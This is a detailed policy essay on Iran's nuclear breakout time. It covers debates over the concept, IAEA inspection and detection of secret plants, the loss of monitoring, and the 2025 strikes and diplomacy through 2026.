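Every country has a breakout time, as Davenport and Masterson observed, though nobody worries about most of them. Christopher Ford's *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024) gives the example of Germany, which belongs to a consortium that enriches uranium on an industrial scale. Iran's breakout time alarmed people because of their beliefs about its government, which the calculation does not take into account.

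Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, traced the problem to American nuclear debates in the Cold War, which focused on the balance of forces and treaty loopholes and neglected the Soviet goals that determined whether either mattered. Lebovic saw the same preference for tangible indicators in policy towards Iran. An earlier example was the dispute over where to draw a military red line. Obama drew it at Iran having a weapon, and Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, drew it at Iran being able to make one. Hymans and Gratias (2013), in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, argued that Netanyahu's position implicitly treated a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as essentially a bomb.

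Davenport and Masterson's main evidence was that Iran's breakout time had fallen from twelve months to between three and six months during the year to June 2020, with no sign of a decision to build a weapon. They concluded that limits on enrichment should be combined with economic investment in Iran and talks on regional security, which might reduce its reasons for wanting a bomb. Ford, a former senior nonproliferation official under Trump, agreed that preventing proliferation was now more a "political" problem than a technical one, but he wanted to influence Iran's choice mainly by deterrence and coercion.

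Intent is also much harder to establish than capacity. American intelligence agencies judged in 2005 that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, and in 2007 that it had halted its weapons programme in 2003. Early in 2024 they wrote that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device, but they dropped this wording from later assessments that year and in 2025. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said the agencies still believed that Iran was not building a weapon, and three months later Trump said she was "wrong".

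Even a correct judgement of a government's intent may become outdated. A government can change its mind in a day, but it needs months or years to build an enrichment plant. A 15-year agreement also has to work under leaders nobody has yet been able to assess. The American assessment of March 2025 rested partly on what Iran's supreme leader had not authorised, and a year later Iran had a different supreme leader. Responsible Statecraft's *Don't listen to Iran deal opponents' phony complaints about 'breakout'* called breakout times "mostly an academic exercise" as long as Iran never tried to break out. That is true, but breakout time matters most if predictions about Iran's intent turn out to be wrong.

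### Whether extra months matter

Several critics, including Nicoullaud (2014), in *Iran Nuclear Deal*, and Crisis Group, thought the difference between breakout times of two and six months, or of six and 24, was too small to bargain over. Thielmann and Wright made the fullest argument. They wrote that the United States might want time to win international support, but that Russia and China would never let the Security Council authorise an attack. Governments with only weeks to stop a breakout would act within weeks, "illegally, maybe, but decisively", so Iran would have no more reason to cheat with a breakout time of two months than with one of six.

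Heeley and Gard (2014), in *Iran Negotiations Cannot Be Based on "Breakout" Alone*, likewise estimated that the United States could react in "weeks, not months" if it planned ahead with its allies. Gard was a retired general and a former president of the National Defense University. He and Heeley did not want to lose a deal by insisting that Iran be kept a full year from a bomb's worth of uranium, though they did not recommend leaving it only a few weeks away.

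Their case was strongest against treating any particular number as essential. In May 2014 Einhorn told a panel that the length of breakout time would "come down to a political judgment", according to a report republished by OpEdNews. He said some people wanted six months or less, some a year, and some up to two years. Later that year, on his blog, Nicoullaud proposed a minimum of six months, which would have let Iran keep about 9,000 IR-1s. He still didn't think governments needed that long to respond, but he chose six months because Kerry had mentioned it and the two sides might agree on it.

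The argument is much weaker for very short breakout times. Before the interim deal, inspectors visited Iran's plants at least every two weeks. Blaise Misztal wrote that most analysts had expected Iran to be able to break out in less than a month by mid-2014, faster than anyone could practically detect. A government that can strike within days gains little from having 24 months instead of 12, but having two months instead of one week could determine whether it notices in time. Einhorn argued that the additional months are also useful if the government wants to try sanctions before force. Snapback later made UN sanctions easier to restore.

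The strikes of June 2025 give mixed support to Gambill's argument that a short window might deter Iran better than a long one. The United States did attack when Iran needed only about a week to make the uranium for a bomb, but its own intelligence agencies had seen no decision to build one. A threat of force deters best if a government can avoid attack by holding back, and a very short window may persuade other governments to attack anyway.

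### Buried plants

Total enrichment capacity may be a poor guide to what a state could produce while under attack. Gambill thought air strikes would quickly stop a breakout at Natanz. Iran's smaller plant at Fordow was inside a mountain, where it could probably survive Israeli bombs and perhaps American ones. Albright had estimated that 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges there would take about a year to make a bomb's worth of uranium from natural feed. That was slow, but Gambill wrote that time "doesn't matter as much" when the centrifuges are deep underground. The period that mattered was when Iran moved equipment into the mountain, and governments were unlikely to start a war over that.

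The final deal partly addressed this objection. It left 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow and barred them from enriching uranium for 15 years. If Iran had broken that rule and used its whole permitted stock of enriched uranium there, the breakout time with those machines would have been about four years by the simple calculation.

A large stock of 60 percent enriched uranium makes a small plant far more dangerous. At Albright and Burkhard's earlier estimate of 3.6 SWU a year per centrifuge, one cascade of about 170 IR-2m centrifuges would take more than eight years to make a significant quantity from natural uranium, but about five weeks from 60 percent. Gambill's argument is therefore a good reason to look at where machines and material are, as well as the total. It also makes the JCPOA's cap on the stock look more valuable, since a buried plant is slow if it has little enriched uranium to feed it.

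American bombs could reach more than Gambill expected. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reported that the strikes of June 2025 had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, including Fordow. About 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent remained unaccounted for. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thought it was probably in sites too deep for American munitions to penetrate. In September 2026, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* described fresh alarm over Pickaxe Mountain, a buried site that Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike.

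### What the number crowded out

In November 2014, *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (Acton, 2014) argued that the United States was bargaining for the wrong thing. The IAEA had found that six countries had violated their nonproliferation commitments: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden nuclear activities, and none had diverted declared material in plain view of inspectors. Acton wanted negotiators to accept more centrifuges in return for better ways to find secret plants. For example, Iran could let inspectors take environmental samples in any publicly accessible place or interview its scientists without minders. He thought Iran might also find this easier to accept than cuts in centrifuges.

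This record is weaker evidence than it looks. States avoid cheating at inspected plants partly because they expect inspectors to catch them, as Acton himself explained, and partly because a slow dash leaves others time to respond. Looser limits on those plants would have made an open breakout more attractive. North Korea fits the pattern only partly, because in 2002 and 2003 it expelled inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then separated plutonium from fuel that the IAEA had been monitoring.

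Gambill complained from the other side that the administration was neglecting inspections, research on better centrifuges and the number of machines Iran might have in storage. He suspected that the reason was domestic politics, and quoted Samore, who had first made the one-year figure prominent, as saying that officials needed it "in order to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". Samore's remark shows that the number was useful in Washington, but it could also have been useful in the negotiations. A State Department official later told congressional researchers that it had been "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals.

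The focus on breakout time also did not displace inspections in the way Acton feared. The final deal cut Iran's installed centrifuges by two-thirds, gave inspectors wider access, and set a time limit for disputes over suspect sites. Negotiators might have obtained more access if they had asked for fewer cuts, but no one can check that.

A clearer distortion came later, when a one-year breakout time became the standard for judging any new agreement. By 2022 Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges, and American officials expected that restoring the JCPOA's limits would no longer bring breakout time back to a year. Opponents called a restored deal, with a breakout time of perhaps six months, "even worse" than the original. *Responsible Statecraft* pointed out that without a deal, breakout time was already about a month and falling. The old target made the agreement look like a failure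 even though it looked like a large improvement over having no deal.

### A ground for preventive strikes

Davenport and Masterson warned in 2020 that breakout time gives the impression that a state must be stopped before it has one bomb's worth of material, and that governments could use this to justify a military strike. Five years later the American government made a similar argument. According to CBS News, an intelligence summary from the day Trump ordered the June 2025 strikes on Iran estimated that the country could build a bomb in three to eight months and found no decision to do so. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, nevertheless said that Iran could make a bomb "within weeks", which "obviously poses an imminent threat". When a CBS interviewer asked whether Iran's leader had ordered a weapon, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the question "irrelevant".

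Leavitt's claim conflated the time needed to produce the uranium with the time needed to build a bomb. The head of American forces in the region had testified that month that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one simple weapon in a week, and for ten in three weeks. Sherman (2025) checked Trump's similar claim that Iran was "weeks away" from a bomb and found that experts' estimates for a launch-ready weapon ranged from months to two years. The confusion Davenport and Masterson described therefore did occur, though it is hard to know how much it influenced the decision to attack. Israel had its own case for war, which included claims that Iran was racing to build a weapon.

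The same argument would have been much harder to make if the breakout time had been long. Nobody could plausibly have said Iran was weeks from a bomb when it had 5,060 IR-1s and 300 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride. People can cite a breakout time of a year to urge patience or one of a week to raise alarm, which is a reason both to keep it long and to state carefully what it measures.

A country's capacity to build a bomb also influences other governments, whatever the country intends. Ford thought Iran's closeness to a weapon had partly deterred Joe Biden and contributed to his opposition to an Israeli strike on Iran's nuclear plants. Brewer noted in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) that such a capability may discourage adversaries from escalating but may also invite a preventive attack. In a podcast interview, *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (Texas National Security Review,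 2026), Brewer was confident that no country would see Iran as a successful case of deterrence without a bomb.

Davenport and Masterson also predicted that a strike would only set back Iran's programme and might persuade Iran to seek a weapon. The first prediction has held up fairly well. According to Ynet, American agencies estimated that Iran needed three to six months to build a bomb before the June strikes, and nine months to a year after them. Whether the strikes will persuade Iran to seek a weapon remains uncertain. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* reports that Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said in October 2025 that he would have supported building a bomb if he could return to his time as defence minister. But in a June 2026 memorandum with the United States, Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire a nuclear weapon.

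## Whether a breakout would be detected early enough

How soon other governments would notice a breakout depends mainly on where the state enriches uranium. Inspectors already have instruments at declared plants and know what normal operation looks like there, but someone would have to find a secret plant before inspectors could monitor it.

### Inspecting a declared plant

IAEA inspectors use seals to tell whether anyone has opened a valve, a cylinder or a store of spare centrifuges since their last visit, and cameras to record what happens between visits. They also compare the operator's uranium records with their own measurements.

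A newer device, described in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016), measures enrichment continuously. A detector on the outside of a pipe counts gamma rays from uranium-235 to measure the density of that isotope in the gas. Pressure and temperature sensors provide the total gas density, and comparing the two densities gives the enrichment. The IAEA announced in January 2016 that it would use such monitors to check Iran's commitments under the JCPOA.

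Inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces inside the plant with cloths, which they send to laboratories. The trade publication NS Energy describes this method as very accurate but slow, and Heinonen allowed at least two months for the first results. Visits can be much quicker, since the IAEA may enter the centrifuge halls at many enrichment plants on two hours' notice. Inspectors compare the piping with photographs that they keep at the plant under seal.

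Inspectors used these methods at Fordow in January 2023. During an unannounced visit, they found that Iran had connected two cascades in a way it had not declared. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared only 60 percent. Iran called this an unintended fluctuation. The inspectors did not learn the enrichment level until weeks after they found the new connection.

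### A plant too large for slow detection

Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, studied how fast the owner of a large commercial plant could misuse it. Their model plant has a capacity of 4 million SWU a year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors and roughly 800 times the capacity the JCPOA allowed Iran. Their simulation calculated, in eight-second steps, the amount and enrichment of uranium in each stage of a cascade, so it could follow the changeover from producing reactor fuel to producing weapons-grade uranium, which the simple SWU formula leaves out.

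Once the operator had rearranged the cascades, their product passed 90 percent enrichment in about six hours and settled at 94 percent in twelve. The table gives the output in significant quantities. It excludes the rearrangement itself, which Walker and Goldston thought might take anywhere from hours to a few days.

| What the operator does | Output of weapons-grade uranium |
|---|---|
| Converts the whole plant and uses up a month's production of 5% uranium | About 11 in 3 days |
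| Does the same and enriches the waste again | About 29 in a week |
| Converts a quarter of the plant and feeds it from the rest | About 31 a month, for as long as natural uranium arrives |
| Converts a plant one-eighth the size, with its own month's stock | 3.6 in about a week |

These rates are about half of what an ideal calculation would give, and they depend on the scenario. In the 2016 version of the study, the operator converted only an eighth of the plant and did not reuse the waste, and the steady output was 12 a month. In either version the plant could make its first bomb's worth within days, while the IAEA's goal is to detect diversion of unirradiated highly enriched uranium within one month.

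A breakout would leave many signs. Enrichment would rise in the pipes and cylinders, and the cylinders would emit more neutrons. Less uranium would flow out as product, workers would move cylinders in unusual directions, and deliveries of reactor fuel might fall or stop. But some of the most useful measurements come from the operator's own scales. The operator could falsify those measurements, or explain odd readings by reporting that part of the plant was down for maintenance.

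Walker and Goldston therefore proposed IAEA-sealed flow meters, seals that report tampering remotely, cameras with software that detects changes to the piping, and lasers that detect the gas released when somebody opens a pipe. To protect commercial secrets, each device might send only a short message every six hours, showing whether it was working and whether an inspector should come. False alarms would have to be very rare, or plant owners would stop cooperating. Los Alamos National Laboratory has since described devices that measure gas pressure and flow from outside the pipe, so inspectors would not have to cut into it.

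With such equipment, the IAEA might learn of misuse within a day, and its director general can call the governing board together within hours. But governments would still have only days to respond. A two-week delay would have used up about 4 percent of a one-year breakout time at the small plant the JCPOA allowed. At the model plant, two weeks could yield material for more than a dozen bombs. The JCPOA's limits on Iran's capacity therefore did more for timely detection than better instruments could have.

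### The dispute over 24 days

In April 2015 Energy Secretary Moniz said the United States expected inspectors to have access "anytime, anywhere". The final JCPOA did not provide such access, as opponents such as Senator Tom Cotton pointed out. If the IAEA suspected secret work at a site and Iran refused entry, they had 14 days to settle the matter. The Joint Commission then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, by a vote of at least five of its eight members, and Iran had three days to comply. If Iran still refused after those 24 days, it would be in breach, and sanctions could return.

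Critics feared that Iran would use the 24 days to remove the evidence. Acton replied in *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal* (2015) that uranium traces are extremely hard to remove. Iran had tried to clean the Kalaye Electric Factory, a secret centrifuge site, after its programme became public in 2002. Syria had done the same at Al Kibar after Israel bombed a reactor there in 2007. IAEA inspectors still found nuclear material at both sites, which helped persuade the agency's board to declare both countries in violation. Acton thought a perfect clean-up, if possible at all, would take many months.

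Later evidence supported Acton on this point. In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Rauf (2025), a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, recounts that inspectors sampled three Iranian sites in 2019 and 2020 and found signs of nuclear material from work that Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s. Rauf adds that the agency thought Iran might have moved contaminated equipment and material from the sites in late 2003 and early 2004. The traces proved that Iran had hidden something, but inspectors found them only about 15 years later and still did not know where it had gone.

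Acton's reply also covers only work that uses nuclear material. Much weaponisation work involves tests with conventional explosives, electronics and computer models, and a state might clear these from a room in 24 days without leaving any uranium behind. The delay mattered little for a secret enrichment plant under the JCPOA, because 24 days is about a fifteenth of the one-year breakout time. It would matter far more with a breakout time of one week, as in early 2025.

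Access also helps only if inspectors know which building to ask to see. Acton wrote that the IAEA could not search every place where Iran might hide a plant, so it needed a lead. The JCPOA provided several ways to get one. Iran had to apply the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. Inspectors would monitor centrifuge components and uranium from the ore-concentrate stage, and a working group would oversee nuclear-related imports. To build a secret plant, Iran would have had to obtain both uranium and centrifuges outside this system, and either effort might have revealed the plant. Acton still warned that small centrifuge plants are difficult to find and that nobody could guarantee finding one.

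### How secret sites came to light

The best-known discoveries give some idea of how long a state can hide a plant. The starting dates are approximate because outsiders had to reconstruct them.

| Site or programme | Secret work began | Who found it, and when | Condition when found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | Early 1980s | Inspectors with special powers after the Gulf War, 1991 | Had enriched only small amounts |
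| Libya's centrifuge programme | 1995–1997 | American and British intelligence; Libya admitted it in December 2003 | Had not enriched any uranium |
| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | About 2001 | Israeli intelligence, by early 2007 | Nearly finished |
| North Korea's centrifuge plant at Yongbyon | By 2009 | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists, November 2010 | Apparently running |
| Iran's plant at Natanz | About 2000 | An Iranian exile group made it public, August 2002 | Under construction |
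| Iran's plant at Fordow | By 2007 | Western intelligence; three governments made it public, September 2009 | Unfinished |

Routine IAEA inspections did not uncover any of these sites. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that safeguards largely missed Iraq's programme, and that its discovery prompted the reforms that produced the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors usually confirmed what others had already found. Without foreign intelligence and Iraq's defeat in a war, several of these programmes might have stayed secret much longer.

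The delays run from more than a year to about nine years, measured from the start of the work. All are longer than a one-year breakout time, but a secret plant takes years to build, and detection is early enough if it comes before the plant has made enough material for a bomb. Discovery met that standard in five of the six cases. The exception is North Korea, which had expelled inspectors in April 2009. When it unveiled the plant, nobody outside the country could say how much uranium it had enriched there or elsewhere.

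This is a better record than critics of the JCPOA suggested, but it includes only sites that somebody eventually found. Future plants may also be harder to spot. Allison and Herzog argue that, with artificial intelligence and 3D printing, states' methods of hiding weapons work could improve faster than inspectors' methods of finding it. They simulate what would follow, but they chose the starting values themselves and do not present the results as a forecast.

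A secret plant can also be much smaller, and so harder to find, if the state already has highly enriched uranium. In the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Detecting and Blocking Iran's Nuclear Breakout* (2024), Heinonen estimated that the last step to weapons grade would need fewer than 1,000 advanced centrifuges in a small space that is fairly easy to hide. Starting from natural uranium, Iran would need about 1,400 IR-2m centrifuges to make one significant quantity in a year, along with a secret supply of uranium and a plant to turn it into gas. Rauf notes that about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent could fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across.

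### The loss of monitoring in Iran

Iran cut off the data behind breakout estimates in stages. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the JCPOA's extra monitoring, and the rule that a state must report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. From then on, inspectors could not visit the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges. In June 2022 Iran took down 27 IAEA cameras.

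Inspectors could still enter the enrichment plants until mid-2025, so the estimates published up to then had a sound basis for declared sites. According to Rauf, the IAEA had verified 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges before the attacks of June 2025. The agency did not know how many more centrifuges Iran had made and stored elsewhere.

Inspections stopped when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) put Iran's stock at the time of the attack at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest, partly from the plants' operating records. The agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran still had, where it was, whether enrichment had stopped, or how many centrifuges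 Iran had.

The IAEA's next major concern was the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which no inspector had ever seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* placed it inside the tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran also kept highly enriched uranium. In early 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance in satellite images, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

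In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it still did not know the Iranian enrichment plant's exact location, its status, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also still could not account for the highly enriched uranium. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they had not done so for 17 months. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant in June and September 2026, but it runs on Russian fuel, so they could learn almost nothing there about Iranian enrichment.

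Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and said the agency had to keep what it learned confidential. Iran's fear that inspection data could help an attacker choose targets is understandable, but without that data other governments have to assume the worst.

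### Why current estimates are guesses

The number of surviving centrifuges is as uncertain as the stock. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reported the Institute's conclusion that the strikes knocked out nearly all the machines at the three bombed locations and left no visible way to produce weapons-grade uranium there. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, some centrifuges probably survived, possibly at the plant that inspectors never visited. Both could be right, because the Institute counted only machines at the bombed plants, not those stored elsewhere.

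The table shows how much this uncertainty affects the time needed to make one significant quantity. It uses the simple calculation from earlier and assumes that each machine provides 3.6 SWU a year and that setup takes no time.

| Uranium that Iran can use | With 170 centrifuges | With 1,000 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched to 60% | 5 weeks | 6 days |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 2.4 years | 5 months |
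| Natural | 8 years | 17 months |

If Iran has no working centrifuges, it cannot break out until it builds some. The available evidence does not rule out any of these cases, so anyone who gives a single breakout time has assumed a stock of enriched uranium and a number of working centrifuges. An analyst can still defend a single estimate as a worst case, but should state those assumptions with it.

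Breakout time may even have run out unnoticed. A single hidden cascade of 170 machines, running without interruption, could enrich the whole 440 kg to weapons grade in about 11 months, and inspectors have been absent for longer than that. The IAEA cannot exclude this, though its June report describes no sign that Iran has done it. A hidden plant would also need power, skilled staff and uranium moved out of storage, any of which foreign intelligence agencies might notice.

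### What would restore the estimate

Rauf thinks the agency's first priority should be to locate the uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency's records from May and June 2025 are a good starting point, because they include a count of the tagged cylinders and their contents. If the cylinders are intact, inspectors could weigh them, measure the uranium's enrichment and compare the results with those records.

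The work would be much harder where bombs burst or buried cylinders. Teams would have to deal with unexploded munitions and toxic uranium compounds, and some of the uranium may have scattered too widely to measure. Inspectors could account for nine-tenths of the 60 percent stock and still be unable to rule out that Iran had kept enough for a bomb, because the remaining tenth contains about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity.

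The centrifuge count would take longer to rebuild. Inspectors have had no access to the workshops since February 2021, so they would need production records, staff interviews, and access to the Isfahan plant and any storage sites. They would also need the Additional Protocol to look for machines Iran had not declared. For some years, any breakout estimate would probably have to be a range.

The IAEA has asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return and says it could resume work at short notice. If Iran allowed only one step at first, checking the uranium enriched to 60 percent would narrow the estimate most.

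## Whether warning led to action: Iran from 2018 to 2026, and North Korea

Other governments could watch Iran's breakout time fall from about a year in early 2019 to about a week in early 2022. The United States restored sanctions and later tried to negotiate, and Iran's main plant was sabotaged, apparently by Israel. Israel and the United States did not bomb Iran's plants until June 2025, more than three years after the American estimate first reached one week.

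### The fall from a year to a week

Most of the later estimates come from American officials. Colin Kahl, by then the Pentagon's top policy official, told a House committee in February 2023 that Iran would have needed about 12 months in 2018 and now needed "about 12 days", according to Good Morning America. Crisis Group (2021) recorded an estimate that Antony Blinken gave as Secretary of State in February 2021. Hansler and Atwood's *Blinken says Iran’s nuclear weapon breakout time is probably down* reported another he gave in July 2024. The Congressional Research Service cites a State Department official for the March 2022 figure. The last estimate before the strikes comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 DIA Statement for the Record* (2025).

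| Date | Breakout estimate | Who gave it | What other governments were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | About 12 months | Kahl, looking back | The United States left the JCPOA and began restoring sanctions |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months (range 3.1–4.6) | Albright and Burkhard | European governments had just opened the JCPOA's dispute procedure |
| February 2021 | 3–4 months | Blinken | The United States offered to return to the JCPOA |
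| March 2022 | As little as one week | State Department official | Talks on restoring the JCPOA |
| February 2023 | About 12 days | Kahl | The talks had failed and American sanctions continued |
| July 2024 | One or two weeks | Blinken | American sanctions continued |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | Defense Intelligence Agency | American-Iranian talks; Israel attacked in June |

Iran's breakout time roughly halved between 2018 and 2020, a less steep fall than it appears. The twelve-month figure for breakout time under the deal left out the stored IR-2m centrifuges, which Albright and Burkhard included in their estimate for February 2020. With those centrifuges included, breakout time under the deal had been seven to eight months.

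After March 2022 the official estimate of breakout time hardly moved, though Iran was still making progress. The State Department had already given a figure of one week two years before Blinken's "one or two weeks", although Hansler and Atwood called his estimate the shortest American officials had ever mentioned. By November 2024, American intelligence judged that Iran's uranium stock would be enough for "more than a dozen nuclear weapons" if Iran enriched it further. Once the time needed to produce the first bomb's worth of material is down to days, it can't fall much more, and the number of bombs a state could produce enough material for within a month becomes the more useful figure.

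Officials and journalists were also unclear about what breakout time meant. In April 2022 Blinken said that it was down to a matter of weeks, and TRT World's *US 'worried' Iran could develop nuclear bomb 'in weeks'* reported this as the time Iran needed to build a weapon. In late 2024, USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran’s Nuclear Advances* estimated separately that Iran could produce enough uranium for a bomb in as little as ten days, and that building a warhead and mounting it on a missile would take several further months or more than a year.

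### Responses from 2018 to 2024

The United States took its largest step of these years before Iran's breakout time had changed. Trump left the agreement in May 2018, while Iran was keeping to the limits, and sanctions followed. He objected that the deal did not restrict missiles or support for armed groups, and that it would let Iran reach the brink of a breakout over time. His stated reasons therefore included the short breakout time that the agreement was expected to permit in the 2030s.

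Iran waited a year after the United States left the deal, then broke the limits a little at a time. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA reported a stock of 205.0 kg of enriched uranium, 2.2 kg over the cap. A week later Iran was enriching to 4.5 percent, above the limit of 3.67 percent. By 19 February 2020 it had 1,020.9 kg, five times the permitted amount. Critics of the deal had predicted small steps like these, although Iran took them openly, and the critics had not expected the United States to leave first.

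France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take it to the Security Council. The Trump administration was the government most willing to enforce the deal, and in August it tried to trigger snapback, the deal's main enforcement tool. Most members of the Council replied that the United States had given up that right by leaving the agreement, and the attempt failed.

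Breakout time was plainly a reason for the Biden administration's Iran policy. When Blinken gave his estimate of three to four months, he said it gave the United States "an incentive to try to put Iran back in the nuclear box". The administration began indirect talks with Iran in Vienna in April 2021. That same month, an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Israel did not officially claim the attack, so no reason was given for it. According to *US Intelligence Says Iran Is ‘Not Building a Nuclear Weapon’*, an article on the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com, Iran first enriched uranium to 60 percent in response to this sabotage. So an attack that damaged centrifuges ended up shortening breakout time, because little enrichment work remains between 60 percent and weapons grade.

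The talks failed in 2022. In *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?* (2021), Ariel Levite, a former senior official of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, had argued that Iran's progress since 2018 was the gravest obstacle, because negotiators could not take away what Iranian engineers had learned. The fall in breakout time gave the United States a reason to negotiate, but it also meant that the old limits would achieve less.

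For the next two and a half years, the main multilateral response was criticism. The IAEA's board censured Iran four times between June 2022 and November 2024, mostly for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran removed IAEA cameras around the time of the first vote, began enriching to 60 percent at Fordow after the second, and announced after the fourth that it would start up additional advanced centrifuges. Each of these steps either shortened breakout time or made it harder to estimate.

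### What limits like those of 2015 could still buy

American officials no longer expected the JCPOA's limits to restore a one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned to run more efficient centrifuges. Brewer pointed out in October 2021 that without that experience, Iran would probably have had to use less efficient ones in a breakout.

*Coming Up Short* calculated a breakout time of four to five months for the old limits. That would rise to only six or seven months under a "zero-zero" deal, in which Iran would stop enriching for a period and keep no enriched uranium. Press reports said American and Iranian negotiators were discussing such a deal. The author compared the problem to a race in which the runner has become much faster. Negotiators can move the starting line back, but no further than zero centrifuges.

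The calculation depends mostly on how fast Iran could install machines. Suppose a cascade has 170 centrifuges and each does 6 SWU a year, as in *Coming Up Short*. One cascade then adds about 1,020 SWU a year, and six cascades add more than the whole capacity that the JCPOA allowed. If Iran starts with nothing and installs *n* cascades a month at a steady pace, the work done after *t* months is

W = 1,020 · n · t² / 24

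where W is in SWU. The square appears because each month's machines add to those already running. Setting W to the 5,020 SWU needed to make a significant quantity from natural uranium gives the last column of the table. The middle column adds the output of 5,060 IR-1s and subtracts the 860 SWU already stored in the permitted 300 kg of hexafluoride.

| New cascades per month | Starting from the JCPOA's limits | Starting from no centrifuges and no enriched uranium |
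|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 months | No breakout |
| 1 | 6.1 months | 10.9 months |
| 2 | 4.9 months | 7.7 months |
| 3 | 4.3 months | 6.3 months |
| 6 | 3.3 months | 4.4 months |

Like the earlier results from the ideal formula, these times are too short for real cascades. *Coming Up Short* gets longer times for six cascades a month because it counts each machine only from the month after installation and assumes a less efficient process, which takes about 5,700 SWU in all. But the pattern does not depend on these details. Giving up every centrifuge and all enriched uranium gains little more than a month at six cascades a month, and almost five months at one cascade a month.

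A new agreement that aimed at a full year of breakout time would therefore have to control how many centrifuges Iran has in storage and how fast it can make more. By the simple calculation, even a zero-zero deal gives a year only if Iran installs less than one cascade a month. *Coming Up Short* acknowledges that nobody outside Iran knows the true rate. Iran installed six cascades a month in 2025, but it may have drawn on a stockpile to do so. Bombing has since damaged its factories, and it may lack raw materials. The paper recommends a deal that would destroy any stored centrifuges and return inspectors to the workshops.

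Levite had proposed something similar in 2021. Iran would send its advanced centrifuges, along with their parts and manufacturing equipment, to a third country until 2031. Inspectors would also start monitoring the JCPOA's ban on weapon design work, which nobody had ever put into practice. Levite thought this would give more than a year of warning. That seems optimistic because a state can easily hide such work, but some monitoring would be better than none when enrichment takes so little time.

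Better centrifuges also speed up enrichment at a secret plant. Albright and Burkhard estimated in 2020 that 3,000 IR-2ms at a hidden site, supplied with low-enriched uranium, could make enough material for a bomb in about 3.1 months. Before the JCPOA, Iran had prepared space at Natanz for about 3,000 of these machines but installed only a third of them. Neither the agreement nor the IAEA ever established how many of the others Iran had made.

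### June 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

Trump returned to office in 2025 and restored what he called maximum pressure. In March he wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, giving Iran 60 days to reach an agreement. Talks opened in Oman on 12 April. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked the next day, 62 days after the talks began, and American bombers joined in on 22 June.

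(The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026. The board did pass a resolution that month, but Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) describes it as a demand for access that stopped short of a referral.)

The board based its finding on years of poor cooperation over nuclear material at undeclared sites, not on breakout time. Most of the material was left over from work that Iran had abandoned two decades earlier. Israel's reasons did include time. Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, was taking steps to turn it into weapons, and could have a weapon within months or a year.

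None of this explains why the attack came in June 2025 rather than in 2022 or 2023, when the American estimate was already about as short. By June 2025, the deadline had passed without a deal, Trump was more willing than Biden had been to use force, and Iran was less able to hit back. In its May statement, the Defense Intelligence Agency described Hezbollah, Iran's most important ally in a war with Israel, as badly degraded, and said Israeli air strikes had shown that Israel could reach targets anywhere in Iran. The short breakout time was probably necessary to the case for attacking, but the timing seems to have depended more on opportunity.

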